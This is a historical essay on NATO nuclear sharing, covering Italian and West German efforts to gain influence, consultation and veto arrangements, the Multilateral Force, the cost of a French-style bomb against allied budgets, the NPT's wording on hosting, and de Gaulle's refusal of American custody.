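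Italy got less standing than it hoped for. Alessandrini himself had expected American interest to fall once the United States had missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from home. Italy's thirty Jupiters were gone by 1963. In early 1964 Roberto Ducci, a senior foreign ministry official, was still telling the American ambassador that Italy wanted "a first class status" in NATO's strategic planning. In January 1979 the American, British, French and West German leaders met in Guadeloupe and discussed new missiles for Europe without Italy, although it had hosted American nuclear weapons for about two decades.

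The Italian government responded by offering to host the new missiles. Ducci wrote that December that the missiles gave Italy its first chance since the war to join the Western group that would negotiate with Moscow. Nuti concludes that Italy still did not gain equality with the other Europeans, although other governments, especially the American one, saw its willingness to host as a sign of growing responsibility. Italy evidently kept hosting in the hope of gaining standing, so the disappointing result doesn't count against standing as a motive.

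### From Pearson's slogan to the Athens guidelines

The allies closest to Washington were the first to demand a say in the use of nuclear weapons. *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation* (Jones, 2011) describes how British governments pressed from 1950 to 1954 for a formal agreement that the Americans would consult them before using the atomic bomb. The Americans were determined to decide alone.

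Jeffrey Michaels (2023), in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, traces the same argument across NATO. In January 1954 Dulles announced that the United States would depend on its capacity to retaliate instantly, "by means and at places of our own choosing". Lester Pearson, the Canadian foreign minister, could not tell whether "our" included the allies, and "instantly" seemed to leave no time to ask them. That March he suggested the slogan "No annihilation without consultation". He wanted the allies to agree on decisions collectively without slowing action in an emergency, but NATO never found a way to guarantee both.

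Dulles told the North Atlantic Council, where all member governments sit, that Washington would consult its allies but that the methods of consultation must not endanger their security. He also said that NATO should treat nuclear weapons as conventional ones. That would leave little to consult about, because a decision to go to war would already include a decision to use them.

Italy's request was narrower than Pearson's. It already had a dual-key arrangement for the Jupiter missiles, and in 1961 it wanted the same right over every American nuclear weapon on its territory. That July the U.S. State Department (1961) told its embassy in Rome to resist, because no other stockpile agreement had such a clause and other allies might ask for one if they heard of it. They might then want physical controls to enforce it, which could slow NATO's response in an emergency. The embassy could offer a sentence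 saying that the NATO commander's procedures would follow approved NATO plans, in which Italy supposedly already had a voice.

This did not satisfy the Italians. By September Norstad was willing to give them a "consent for use" agreement, according to a U.S. State Department telegram from Rome. In notes exchanged on 13 January 1962, which the American Embassy in Rome sent to Washington, the two governments committed to using the weapons "only in agreement". Each would decide based on the circumstances and its treaty duty to help an ally under attack. Either could ask to review the procedure if NATO later adopted one of its own. Italian military authorities would also learn how many weapons the Americans planned to bring.

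On paper this gave Italy a veto. But Washington kept it out of the stockpile agreement and put it in a separate secret note, where other allies were less likely to find it. No new device enforced it. American guards, and later coded locks, could enforce an American refusal to release a bomb, but if American forces in Italy had been ordered to fire their own weapons without Italian consent, Rome would have had only the note to rely on.

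For the alliance as a whole, ministers adopted guidelines at Athens in May 1962. The Athens guidelines described three cases:

- After a Soviet nuclear attack, the chances to consult would be "extremely limited".
- After a large-scale conventional attack, the allies "anticipated" that consultation would take place.
- After a more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold, any decision to use nuclear weapons "would be subject to prior consultation" in the North Atlantic Council.

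The promise was therefore firmest when there was the most time to keep it. That year the United States also agreed to consult the council about using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, again if time permitted.

The guidelines left out how any of this would happen. In July 1962 a Pentagon paper called the decision process "obscure" and referred to "unspecified NATO authorities" who would authorise the NATO commander to act. Senior officers also disagreed about how it worked. In 1960 General Adolf Heusinger, the head of the West German armed forces, believed that the commander needed the council's unanimous approval. Norstad thought the council would decide once the president had released the weapons, but later hinted that he would have spoken to the countries concerned one by one. Asked during a 1966 exercise what he did with requests to release weapons, his successor, Lemnitzer, answered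 that he put them on the Secretary General's desk.

### Why a veto cut both ways

A veto over American weapons would have let a European government stop the United States from starting a nuclear war that it did not want. But if one ally had a veto over NATO's weapons, the others would want one too. A distant ally might then block the defence of a country under attack, and the Soviet Union would have less reason to fear attacking. As Michaels puts it, fifteen fingers on the nuclear trigger also meant fifteen on the safety catch. The American veto posed a worse version of this problem, because a president might refuse to use the weapons on which Europe's defence relied.

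West German officials expected a late decision to use nuclear weapons to lead to widespread destruction of the German interior, so they preferred a quick one, which long consultations among fifteen governments would prevent. They also thought the deterrent would be less credible if several governments could block its use. They therefore saw advantages in leaving the decision to the US president, as long as they had a chance to influence him first.

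Influence could also be a burden at home. In the mid-1950s some in the Danish government worried that taking part in nuclear decisions carried considerable responsibility, and that if the public learned Denmark could influence those decisions, it would press the government strongly to oppose any use of the weapons. A government with no say could tell voters that the decision was not its own. British ministers saw a different domestic constraint in West Germany in 1983, judging that its politics ruled out even an indirect share in control over missiles that could hit the Soviet Union. Governments in this position may have been more comfortable with a vague promise of consultation than with a veto.

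### The Multilateral Force

Adenauer had been relaxed about control in 1961, but by January 1963, according to Hughes's survey, he was complaining that West Germany lacked a voice. That month George Ball, the American under secretary of state, was in Bonn to explain a plan meant to give it one.

The plan was the Multilateral Force (MLF), a jointly owned fleet that Merchant soon promoted around Europe. The U.S. Embassy in Germany's *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State* records that one of Ball's German hosts welcomed the American initiative, saying Europe alone could not have produced such a proposal. But he recalled that an earlier proposal, made by Norstad in 1960, had come to nothing, and he asked whether a force at sea might call into question NATO's strategy of defending West Germany close to its border.

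*The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) traces the plan's short history. The Eisenhower administration announced it to the allies in December 1960. Two years later Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested that it might consist of bombers, submarines and tactical weapons. In February 1963 Kennedy settled on surface ships. Crews of mixed nationality would operate them under NATO's commander, and any member could join. Washington hoped to satisfy Germany's wish for a voice while preventing a German national force.

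According to Susanna Schrafstetter's *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2004), the fleet would have given West Germany "a limited say" over Western nuclear forces. Its say would have been limited because the United States had a veto. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, understood that the participants would decide unanimously, so any of them could stop a launch. He feared that West Germany would then press for majority voting, which would remove the American veto.

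Some Western proposals did go in that direction. In February 1963 the nuclear strategist Klaus Knorr suggested that all fifteen allies govern a NATO missile force by consensus in peacetime, but that five decide by majority in war. Three non-nuclear allies could then have outvoted the United States and Britain, which Michaels considers scarcely credible. After he retired, Norstad proposed majority voting in a smaller group that included West Germany. Any country that lost the vote could have withheld its own nuclear forces, except those already committed to NATO.

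The MLF's supporters never resolved the problem of the American veto. If it stayed, the Germans would help pay for and crew a fleet that Washington could still refuse to fire, and they feared Washington's reluctance most. Removing it would mean that other countries could take the United States into a nuclear war against its president's judgement.

The plan finally failed for political reasons. In the autumn of 1963 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy that Moscow would sign a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons if the Americans dropped the MLF. The West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, alarmed other allies by saying that Bonn and Washington would share nuclear weapons on their own if NATO could not agree. In December 1964 President Lyndon Johnson ordered his officials to stop pressing the allies, and leaked the order to a newspaper to make it public.

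Britain, which was uneasy about German access to nuclear weapons, then proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead. It would have combined British bombers and submarines with American submarines and a few jointly crewed ships for the other allies. Johnson concluded that no plan would satisfy both Britain and Germany. Strauss said the British proposal had defeated the earlier plan for a shared fleet, and neither force was ever built.

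### What the Nuclear Planning Group offered instead

Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, wanted a simpler arrangement in which the allies got more information and a part in planning, but no ships or warheads. At a meeting of defense ministers in Paris in the early summer of 1965, he proposed a special committee on nuclear consultation. It started work that November with three working groups on intelligence, communications and nuclear planning.

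The planning group consisted of the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey. At its first meeting, in Washington in February 1966, it discussed the nuclear threat to the alliance, the available forces, the plans for using them and the possible results of a nuclear war. In April it drew up a programme of work on the targets, tasks and objectives of NATO's nuclear strike forces. In December 1966 the allies set up a permanent body to continue the committee's work, the Nuclear Planning Group, which France did not join. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy had permanent seats, and other members took turns until 1979.

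This was a gain for governments whose crews had trained with weapons they knew little about. Ministers who took part could question American plans before a crisis, and those plans partly determine a president's options in a war. But Michaels finds that the Planning Group had no substantive role in deciding on nuclear use in wartime, because its remit covered only peacetime policy. In a war, requests to use the weapons would have gone to the North Atlantic Council or to the Defence Planning Committee, in which France did not take part.

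Hosting weapons also doesn't fully explain which allies got a place in these talks. Denmark sat on McNamara's committee although it wanted no share in nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy were hosts and had permanent seats, but they were also the two largest European allies without nuclear weapons of their own. Belgium, the Netherlands, Greece and Turkey were hosts too, but had to take turns holding seats.

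### What each host obtained

Hosts did win one advantage in the consultation rules. In April 1967 West Germany insisted that host countries should have a "special influence" on decisions to use nuclear weapons. A year later the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected, which were those where the weapons would be used or launched, those that supplied the warheads, and those that supplied or crewed the delivery systems. Norway, which had no American nuclear weapons, had fared worse. In 1960 it asked that nobody use such weapons on its territory without its approval, but Norstad promised only to obtain approval "to the maximum practicable extent".

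Beyond this, the hosts' rights varied a good deal:

| Host | Veto over American weapons on its soil | Consultation | Planning Group seat, 1966–79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Joint decision by president and prime minister | Direct talks between the two leaders | Permanent |
| Italy | Joint decision under the notes of 1962 | NATO guidelines, with "special weight" | Permanent |
| West Germany | Over its own aircraft and missiles only | Agreements with the United States (1960s) and Britain (1971), besides NATO's | Permanent |
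| Belgium, Netherlands, Greece, Turkey | Over their own aircraft and missiles; no wider veto known | NATO guidelines, with "special weight" | Rotating |

Hosts' vetoes were probably most dependable where the hosts owned the aircraft or missiles. In the 1980s hosts gained a similar power over American cruise missiles, although American crews operated them. The preferred plan was to drive the launchers out of their bases to firing areas in the countryside, which needed the host's cooperation. A US Senate report of 1985 called this "an effective potential veto". In 1983 Britain considered asking for a formal dual-key arrangement for these missiles, but decided that it would suggest a loss of confidence in the Americans.

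The promises of consultation were weaker, and some hosts may have received no such promise. The National Security Archive (2020) describes a Kennedy-era document on American deployments in countries whose governments the US government thought it did not need to consult.

In 1968 NATO's Secretary General, Manlio Brosio, tried to clarify the rules by sending governments a questionnaire about who could start a consultation and who would make the final decision. Only the United States chose not to answer. British and Canadian representatives suggested that the council or the Defence Planning Committee should be able to veto the use of weapons even after the president had released them. The Americans objected that an enemy might then try to paralyse the alliance by knocking out a single channel of communication.

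There was some sense in this objection, but the arrangements that Washington preferred gave the allies very little influence. A 1969 Pentagon memorandum observed that the United States need not consult NATO, even about a formal request from the NATO commander, until it had tentatively decided to grant the request. Donald Rumsfeld told a NATO meeting in May 1974 that consultation was not meant to produce a collective view. The 1985 Senate report interpreted the Athens guidelines as not requiring consultation.

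Michaels concludes that NATO kept the rules vague on purpose. Clear rules would have exposed disagreements among the allies in peacetime, so governments accepted the risk of chaos in a war. NATO's exercises did little to reduce that risk. In a 1975 exercise, commanders' messages were slow to reach the capitals, and the West German ambassador complained that other countries had not sent high-level officials to play their parts.

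### Influence as a reason to keep the weapons

The claim that hosting brings influence outlived the Cold War. In Bell's interviews, current and former American and NATO officials did not think the American bombs still in Europe had to stay there on purely military grounds. Desmaele (2025), in *Still a useful myth?*, argues that the bombs stay because of what they do for relations among the allies. They give host governments an answer to criticism of their defence spending, spread responsibility for a nuclear strategy that many voters dislike, and oblige American officials to keep talking to the hosts.

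Officials from Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands told researchers and parliaments that hosting US nuclear weapons gives them a privileged position. They cite the "Small Group", an informal circle of the countries most involved in NATO's nuclear operations. Belgium's ambassador to NATO told his parliament in 2019 that the country's nuclear role made up for its shortcomings in other areas. Until 2024 none of the five hosts met NATO's guideline of spending two percent of national income on defence.

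Desmaele doubts that the privileged position brings much influence. The talks with the hosts often deal with the storage and safety of the bombs, while other important discussions take place elsewhere. The "Quad", for example, brings together the three nuclear powers and Germany, but leaves out Italy and the other hosts. Japan and South Korea also regularly consult Washington on nuclear matters without hosting American nuclear weapons, though Desmaele thinks the weapons in Europe make such talks more pressing.

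Hosting also gives the United States influence over the hosts. The Netherlands joined the negotiations for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons but voted against the text, which forbids countries that join from hosting them. A government with American bombs on an air base cannot easily support such a treaty, even if its voters do.

Desmaele acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether governments value these benefits or merely use them to justify the status quo. Some of the claimed benefits are also untested. If hosting excused allies from spending on conventional forces, we would expect them to spend more after the weapons left. The United States removed its last nuclear weapons from Canada in 1984 and from Greece in 2001, but researchers have not established that either withdrawal caused such an increase.

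## The case that allies had no affordable or permitted alternative

Hosting American weapons brought the allies less influence than they had hoped, but most kept hosting them, perhaps because they had no better alternative. A state's outside option is what it can get if it refuses an offer. For an ally that disliked American custody, the obvious outside option was its own bomb. If that cost too much, or if Washington would not permit it, the ally may have accepted American weapons without much liking the terms.

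Blankenship (2018), in *Promises under Pressure*, applies this reasoning to American alliances in general. He argues that the United States does more to reassure an ally that can credibly threaten to act independently of it, and that the threat is more credible if the ally could build nuclear weapons or has other partners. An ally with neither option has to accept more or less what Washington offers.

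### What France paid for its own force

France was the only ally on the Continent to build a nuclear force, so its spending is the best guide to what one cost. Spending on the *force de frappe*, as the French called their nationally owned and controlled force, began modestly. Papers Past's *French Arms Budget Rise*, a news report of November 1959, put atomic work at 42,000 million old francs in a draft military budget of 1,650,000 million, or about 2.5 percent. Half the French army was then in Algeria.

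France's planned spending on its nuclear force soon rose steeply. Coudé du Foresto (1964), in *Projet de loi de programme relative à certains équipements militaires*, compared two multi-year equipment plans for the finance committee of the French Senate. The plan for 1960–64 set aside 6,348 million new francs for the strategic nuclear force, or 1,270 million a year. The plan for 1965–70 set aside 27,383 million, or about 4,570 million a year. The two plans total nearly 34 billion francs, some $6.8 billion at the official exchange rate. The nuclear force would take a little under a fifth of the roughly 146 billion francs that Coudé du Foresto expected France to spend on defence between 1965 and 1970, and half of the equipment money that the plan assigned to particular programmes.

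Other estimates differ considerably. According to the CIA's *The French Nuclear Strike Force Program* (1963), the French armed forces minister, Pierre Messmer, put the force at less than 13 percent of the military budget in 1963 and promised it would not exceed 25 percent by 1970. The CIA suspected the force might cost twice what he said. Chemins de mémoire (2020), a French government history site, gives 50 percent of military spending for the 1960s. This figure is hard to reconcile with the Senate's unless it refers to equipment alone.

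The official figures may have been too low. The Financial Times' *France's Tests Cost of Nuclear Centre in the Pacific Is High* reported in July 1966 that the new test centre had officially cost 2,165 million francs, while *Le Monde* suggested it might be 3,000 to 3,500 million. The 1965–70 plan could also draw on money left over from the previous plan, which raised the nuclear total to 31.5 billion francs. A fifth to a quarter of military spending seems a reasonable estimate of the nuclear share in the later 1960s, though the true share may have been higher.

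France could afford this partly because the Algerian war had ended. Pellenc and Coudé du Foresto (1967), in *Rapport général sur le projet de loi de finances pour 1968*, found that military spending fell from 4.9 to 4.37 percent of national product between 1962 and 1967, even as the nuclear force grew. But the nuclear force's overruns delayed army and navy programmes. The AMX 30 tank was running three years late, and the navy had to wait for a corvette and an attack submarine. The senators also worried that military work was taking many of the country's few researchers. The Sénat's report on the 1969 budget attributed an average delay of more than six months in the nuclear programme itself to rising running costs.

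### A French bill on a Dutch budget

A French-style nuclear programme would have cost the Netherlands or Belgium more than its entire defence spending. France's programme cost an average of 4,570 million francs a year in 1965–70, or about $925 million at the official rate of 4.94 francs to the dollar. The Netherlands spent 2,714 million guilders on defence in 1965, according to NATO (1967), or about $750 million at 3.62 guilders to the dollar. The French programme would therefore have cost 123 percent of Dutch defence spending, and 185 percent of Belgian defence spending.

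The same sum for the other non-nuclear hosts gives very different results:

| Host state | Defence spending, 1965 | In US dollars | French yearly nuclear bill as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 19,915 million marks | $4,980 million | 19% |
| Italy | 1,212 billion lire | $1,940 million | 48% |
| Netherlands | 2,714 million guilders | $750 million | 123% |
| Belgium | 25,036 million Belgian francs | $501 million | 185% |
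| Turkey | 3,821 million liras | $425 million | 218% |
| Greece | 6,290 million drachmas | $210 million | 441% |

The Dutch spent 4.8 percent of their national product on defence in 1964, according to figures the British defence secretary gave Parliament, recorded in Hansard (1966). To add a French-style force to their existing one, they would have needed nearly 11 percent, a larger share than the United States spent.

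These comparisons are rough. The French figure is an average of what parliament authorised over six years, and actual payments lagged behind, so France probably spent less than $925 million in 1965. Messmer's 13 percent, applied to the 1963 budget, gives a lower estimate of at most about $490 million. That was still three quarters of Dutch defence spending that year and slightly more than all of Belgium's. The Dutch defence budget also grew quickly, and by 1970 the government expected to spend 4,002 million guilders, or $1.1 billion (NATO, 1970).

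A smaller country might also have wanted a smaller force. More than a third of the French money went on aircraft, missiles and submarines, and the CIA thought France could have had land-based missiles sooner and more cheaply than the submarines it preferred. An ally could have made a few plutonium bombs for aircraft it already owned. But the French plan still included 15.6 billion francs for nuclear materials and for designing, testing and making the weapons. Spread over six years, that was equal each year to about 70 percent of the 1965 Dutch defence budget. A country that wanted fewer bombs could have saved some of this, but it would still have needed reactors or an enrichment plant, and somewhere to test.

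The calculation also omits the benefits of a national force, which might have replaced some conventional troops and, as French ministers often pointed out, helped civilian industry. But NATO's figures also exclude equipment that the Europeans received as American military aid, which an ally might have lost by building a bomb against Washington's wishes. Including these factors would not change the result for Greece or Turkey, but it might show that the Netherlands could have afforded a force at enormous cost.

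### What hosting cost

Hosting US nuclear weapons was much cheaper than building them, mainly because the ally already had most of the aircraft, crews, airfields and guards it had to supply. Training for nuclear strikes took some time and readiness away from an air force's other missions, but the ally would have bought fighter-bombers anyway, so the cost of hosting in the 1960s is hard to estimate.

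Hosts still look after the fences, monitors and motion detectors around the storage sites, according to Chatham House. The Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Nuclear Weapons Security Costs Expected to Double* reports that NATO paid for over $80 million of improvements at storage sites in five countries from 2000, and planned to spend another $154 million. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites a Pentagon estimate that the United States spent about $100 million a year keeping the weapons in Europe. Even if a single host had paid all of this, the total would have been small compared with the cost of a nuclear programme.

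West Germany did face one large bill. By 1963 American forces were spending about $675 million a year there, according to *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018), and Washington, which was losing gold, pressed Bonn to "offset" this by buying American arms. That sum was nearly three quarters of the French nuclear bill. But Bonn got arms for its money, and it would have faced the same demand without any nuclear weapons on its soil, because the demand was meant to offset spending on American troops.

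### The promise Bonn made in 1954

West Germany could have afforded a bomb. A programme that cost as much as France's would have taken about the same share of West Germany's defence budget as it took of France's. The obstacle was political and dated from the agreements that ended the Allied occupation.

At conferences in London and Paris in 1954, the West German government renounced the production of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in exchange for political sovereignty. The nuclear promise covered only production on West German territory. Bonn had not promised to do without nuclear weapons or to stay out of a programme in another country.

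Chancellor Adenauer soon took an interest in that gap. In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the army by a third. Adenauer was alarmed, and wrote that autumn that American troops would be gone from Germany, and even Europe, within three or four years. At a press conference in February 1957 he spoke of making nuclear weapons with France on French soil. By December West Germany had quietly begun a joint project with France and Italy. Sharing the work would have made a bomb cheaper for all three, and a French site would have kept West Germany within the letter of its promise. De Gaulle cancelled the project in June 1958, soon after he returned to power.

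Bonn did not try again, but it left itself the option. Adenauer told Kennedy that the 1954 promise was valid as long as "circumstances remain unchanged", and said that Dulles had accepted this. American officials could not confirm Dulles's acceptance when they looked into it in 1962. They also doubted that international law gave much support to the principle that a promise lapses when circumstances change. Meanwhile West Germany was building a large civilian nuclear industry. In 1970 the political scientist George Quester estimated that within several years its power stations could produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year.

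### Whether Washington threatened to leave

West Germany had the money for a bomb and would soon have the plutonium, but it did not build one. The usual explanation is that American protection made a bomb unnecessary. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gerzhoy argued from his reading of the period from 1954 to 1969 that protection may not have been enough, and that a powerful state may also have to threaten to abandon its ally before the ally gives up on a bomb. Such a threat would have been serious because a bomb takes years to build. If building one meant losing the Americans, West Germany would have been in most danger during those years, with the Soviet army next door and neither an ally nor a weapon.

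Lanoszka, who disagrees with Gerzhoy, describes the main evidence. In February 1968 Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, met Rainer Barzel, an envoy of the West German chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger. The United States wanted West Germany to sign the new treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the American record, Rostow said that if West Germany chose to defend itself with its own weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and face a very difficult period in which it "might well be destroyed". Gerzhoy believes West German leaders then came under unsustainable pressure to sign.

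Lanoszka doubts that the warning mattered much. Bonn had already decided against a national nuclear force, so Rostow was threatening to punish West Germany for something it did not plan to do. Barzel left the threat out of his memorandum to Kiesinger about the meeting, and Kiesinger never signed the treaty. West Germany signed it in 1969, which Lanoszka attributes to political change at home. The Johnson administration had also chosen patience and persuasion over a ruthless approach.

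Lanoszka also objects more generally that threatening to abandon an ally could easily backfire, because an ally that fears abandonment is the one most likely to want a bomb, as Adenauer's reaction in 1956 suggests. He thinks that American troops on the ground reassure an ally more than treaties or even tactical nuclear weapons do, and that it is much easier to keep an ally from becoming interested in a bomb than to talk it out of one later. Alliances have a mixed record of preventing that interest. He counts over half of the thirty or so states that at least considered nuclear weapons after 1945 as aligned with the United States.

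The dispute over offset payments shows how hard it was for Washington to use the threat of withdrawing troops. In January 1963 Kennedy told his advisers that the United States should be ready to reduce its forces in Germany quickly. The press learned of it, Bonn protested, and in October Secretary of State Dean Rusk publicly promised to keep six divisions there as long as they were needed. The day before, he had privately told the West German defence minister that keeping them there depended on the offset payments. The payments still fell behind. In the first year of the 1964 agreement, Bonn paid only $267 million of the $1.14 billion involved.

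The threat could still have kept Bonn from building a bomb, even though it could not get Bonn to pay on time. Bonn could reasonably guess that Washington would not pull out of Europe over a late payment, but it could be far less sure about a German bomb. It also had to fear the Soviet reaction. Lanoszka himself accepts the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument that Khrushchev started the Berlin crisis of 1958 because he was afraid of Bonn getting nuclear weapons.

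Lanoszka seems to be right that no explicit American threat changed West German policy in 1968. But the earlier decision against a national nuclear force may itself have reflected how badly West Germany needed the Americans. A government that dependent does not have to hear a threat to take account of it. Blankenship's work partly supports this. He finds that Washington extracted a good deal from West Germany because the country was so exposed, but also that it reassured its allies partly to keep them from seeking nuclear weapons. Bonn could use the possibility of a bomb in bargaining even though it could hardly have built one.

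### A treaty that banned the bomb and allowed the host

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, made it illegal for any non-nuclear state that joined to acquire its own nuclear weapons. Under Article I, nuclear states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly. Under Article II, the other members promise not to receive them or make their own.

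Alberque traces how the Americans and Soviets worded the two articles so that German or Dutch pilots could still be trained to drop American bombs, which a plain reading might seem to rule out. The two sides drafted the articles together in New York in September 1966. The Soviet negotiators gave up language that would have banned "participation in" nuclear arrangements, "access" to the weapons, training in their use and their "emplacement" on allied territory. In return, the Americans accepted a ban on transfers through a group of states, which ruled out the Multilateral Force. The Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, agreed that the treaty should deal only with what it prohibited, and that it should cover warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carried them.

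Johnson had already told the Soviet premier that proliferation meant a non-nuclear country acquiring its own nuclear weapons, or the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without the explicit agreement of an existing nuclear power. By that definition, hosting American weapons was acceptable because the Americans kept custody and the president had to consent to their use.

The allies wanted this in writing, and in April 1967 Washington gave them a short list of questions and answers. The Americans explained that the treaty did not deal with the deployment of American weapons on allied territory, because deployment involved no transfer of weapons or control "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", at which point the treaty "would no longer be controlling". They also said that a future European federation could inherit the nuclear status of Britain or France, provided it controlled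 its own defence and foreign policy. The Americans gave the list to the Soviet delegation on 28 April, hoping the Soviets would say nothing about it, and they said nothing.

Russia broke that silence decades later, in April 2015, when its representative told a conference of the treaty's members that NATO violated both articles by training servicemen from non-nuclear states to use nuclear weapons and by including those states in nuclear planning. China objects too. According to *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (van Hooft, 2026), the two governments argue that releasing American weapons to allies in a war would create several new nuclear-armed states. Van Hooft replies that the hosts have no operational control in peacetime, and that nobody can use the weapons without permission from both the American president and European leaders.

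The historical record supports the American reading as far as the Soviet Union is concerned, because Moscow knew how NATO's arrangements worked and dropped the words that would have banned them. The treaty's text supports that reading less, since it contains no exception for war. Rusk and Gromyko agreed on that point in private, and the American answers entered the congressional record only on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature. A state outside both alliances could fairly say that it had never agreed to a treaty that stops applying in wartime.

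Under the treaty, a non-nuclear member could host American weapons only as long as it did not control them. This had been an American condition, and the treaty made it an international rule. That helps explain why no host obtained better terms later, but it cannot explain why the hosts accepted the original terms, because by 1968 American weapons had been in Europe for more than a decade.

### What held each ally back

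Political constraints mattered most for West Germany. It could afford a bomb, and its leaders had shown some interest in one, but it had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. It also depended on American troops, and its neighbours and the Soviet Union feared it.

Italy is harder to judge. It was interested enough to join the project with France, and a nuclear force of its own would have taken about half its defence budget. De Gaulle's decision of 1958 therefore ended the only nuclear project Italy might have been able to afford. But Italian diplomats valued the American missiles mainly for the prestige they brought, so Italy may not have wanted a bomb badly enough to pay for it alone.

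Greece and Turkey could not have built anything like the French force. Belgium and the Netherlands probably could not have either, but their ministers were content with American control and so had no need to work out whether they could afford a bomb.

Britain does not fit the argument and clearly had another reason for hosting American weapons. It had its own nuclear weapons before the Thor missiles arrived, and it went on hosting American weapons even after it bought American Polaris missiles for its submarines.

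The larger difficulty is that an ally could refuse American weapons without building its own, as Norway and Denmark did while staying in NATO. In *NATO Nuclear Burden-Sharing Post-Crimea*, Bell (2021) compares eleven present-day allies that could take part in nuclear sharing, assuming that six do and five do not. He finds that extra cost is a serious obstacle for most of the five, whose defence budgets are generally smaller, and a minor one for most of the six. Washington hardly pressed any of them except Germany, and most senior American officials apparently could not say which allies took part.

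Bell's evidence comes from a much safer period, and Washington may have pushed harder in 1960. Still, the lack of a good alternative explains only why most hosts did not insist on weapons they controlled themselves. They could have kept nuclear weapons off their soil at no financial cost, but they chose to host American ones.

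## Why France refused American custody on its own soil

France would not let the United States store nuclear weapons on French soil, although it wanted such weapons for its own forces more than most host countries did. Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in June 1958, would accept American warheads in France only if France controlled them. He argued that no state would risk its own cities for another country, that a government without control over the weapons on its territory was not sovereign, and that even a small national force could deter an attack. He also used the refusal as leverage to seek a larger role for France in the alliance. He did accept warheads in American custody for French troops in West Germany.

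### A bomb programme older than de Gaulle's return

De Gaulle inherited the French bomb programme from earlier governments. *Unfit for purpose*, a study of France's first nuclear forces by Pelopidas and Philippe, reports that planners settled on bombs carried by aircraft as early as 1956 because France had no experience with long-range missiles. In April 1957 the government ordered a prototype of the Mirage IV bomber. On 11 April 1958 Prime Minister Félix Gaillard officially decided to test a nuclear device. De Gaulle took office seven weeks later and made the test a priority. The first French bomb exploded in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, according to *Franco-American relations*, a collection by CVCE, a research centre on European integration.

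Earlier French leaders had their own reasons for wanting a bomb. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *French nuclear deterrence and Europe* mentions two world wars, doubts about the American commitment, and the Suez crisis of 1956, which left France feeling exposed to nuclear blackmail.

De Gaulle's quarrel with Washington over custody therefore cannot explain why France started to build a bomb. Pelopidas and Philippe go further and argue that the programme had no strategy. In November 1961, after France had ordered fifty bombers, its most senior general complained that none of the service chiefs had produced a worthwhile study of which weapons the country needed. Some of the official arguments for the bomb may well have been afterthoughts. De Gaulle's reasons for refusing to store American weapons are less likely to have been, because he explained them to the Americans within five weeks of taking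 office.

### Whether Washington would risk its own cities

De Gaulle explained his doubts about the American guarantee most fully to Kennedy in Paris in 1961. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), the State Department's record of their talk, he recalled that the United States had a near-monopoly on nuclear weapons when the allies set up NATO's military organisation. Now, he said, each superpower could destroy the other, so an American president would find it extremely difficult to order the use of nuclear weapons, especially if the Soviets attacked with conventional forces alone. He expected the United States to use them only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened, and he thought the same of the Soviet Union, and of France once it had the bomb.

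The tactical weapons in Europe did not reassure him. He said that if a war stayed limited to them, the superpowers would devastate western and central Europe while their own countries escaped unharmed.

Kennedy replied that losing Europe would mean certain defeat for the United States, and that American troops were there so that an attack on the allies would also be an attack on America. De Gaulle answered, "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," but he asked whether anyone could be certain. He suspected that in Kennedy's place he would not know when he would use nuclear weapons.

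In the *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower* of November 1959, de Gaulle said he was entirely convinced of Eisenhower's commitment to Europe. But France would need many years to become a nuclear power, he argued, and nobody could predict American policy that far ahead. The United States had entered the First World War only in 1917, and the Second only after the Germans had occupied France for eighteen months.

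Other Frenchmen were blunter. Maurice Couve de Murville, the foreign minister, told the American embassy in 1961 that a strategy of nuclear retaliation to save Europe had become entirely unrealistic, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*. General Pierre Gallois, a leading French strategist, argued more generally that no aggressor would take seriously a nuclear threat made on behalf of someone else, because the penalties of nuclear war are so severe, according to a summary of his view in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

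De Gaulle was right that one president's promise could not bind his successors. But as long as American soldiers were stationed in Europe, France had less reason to doubt American promises than Gallois's version of the argument suggests.

### Why the defence of France had to be French

De Gaulle's other main argument would have applied even if the American guarantee had been perfect. He made it in a speech to a military audience on 3 November 1959 (*Discours de Charles de Gaulle devant l'Ecole militaire de Saint-Cyr*, CVCE, 1959). If France had to fight a war, he said, it must be France's own war. He argued that governments exist to defend the country's independence and territory, that every French regime since the Merovingian kings had grown out of that need, and that invasion and national disaster had always brought regimes down. A government that let others take over the country's defence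 would therefore lose its reason to exist, even in peacetime, and commanders who were part of a foreign hierarchy would lose their authority over the army and the nation.

France could still coordinate its plans with its allies and fight beside them. But it needed a striking force of its own with atomic weapons at its core. France could make or buy these weapons, as long as it owned them.

French generals in Algeria had revolted against de Gaulle shortly before he met Kennedy, which gave him some evidence for the point about authority. He suggested that years under international command had made such men less used to answering to their own government. But he was careful not to say that NATO had caused the revolt, which the war in Algeria seems to explain much better.

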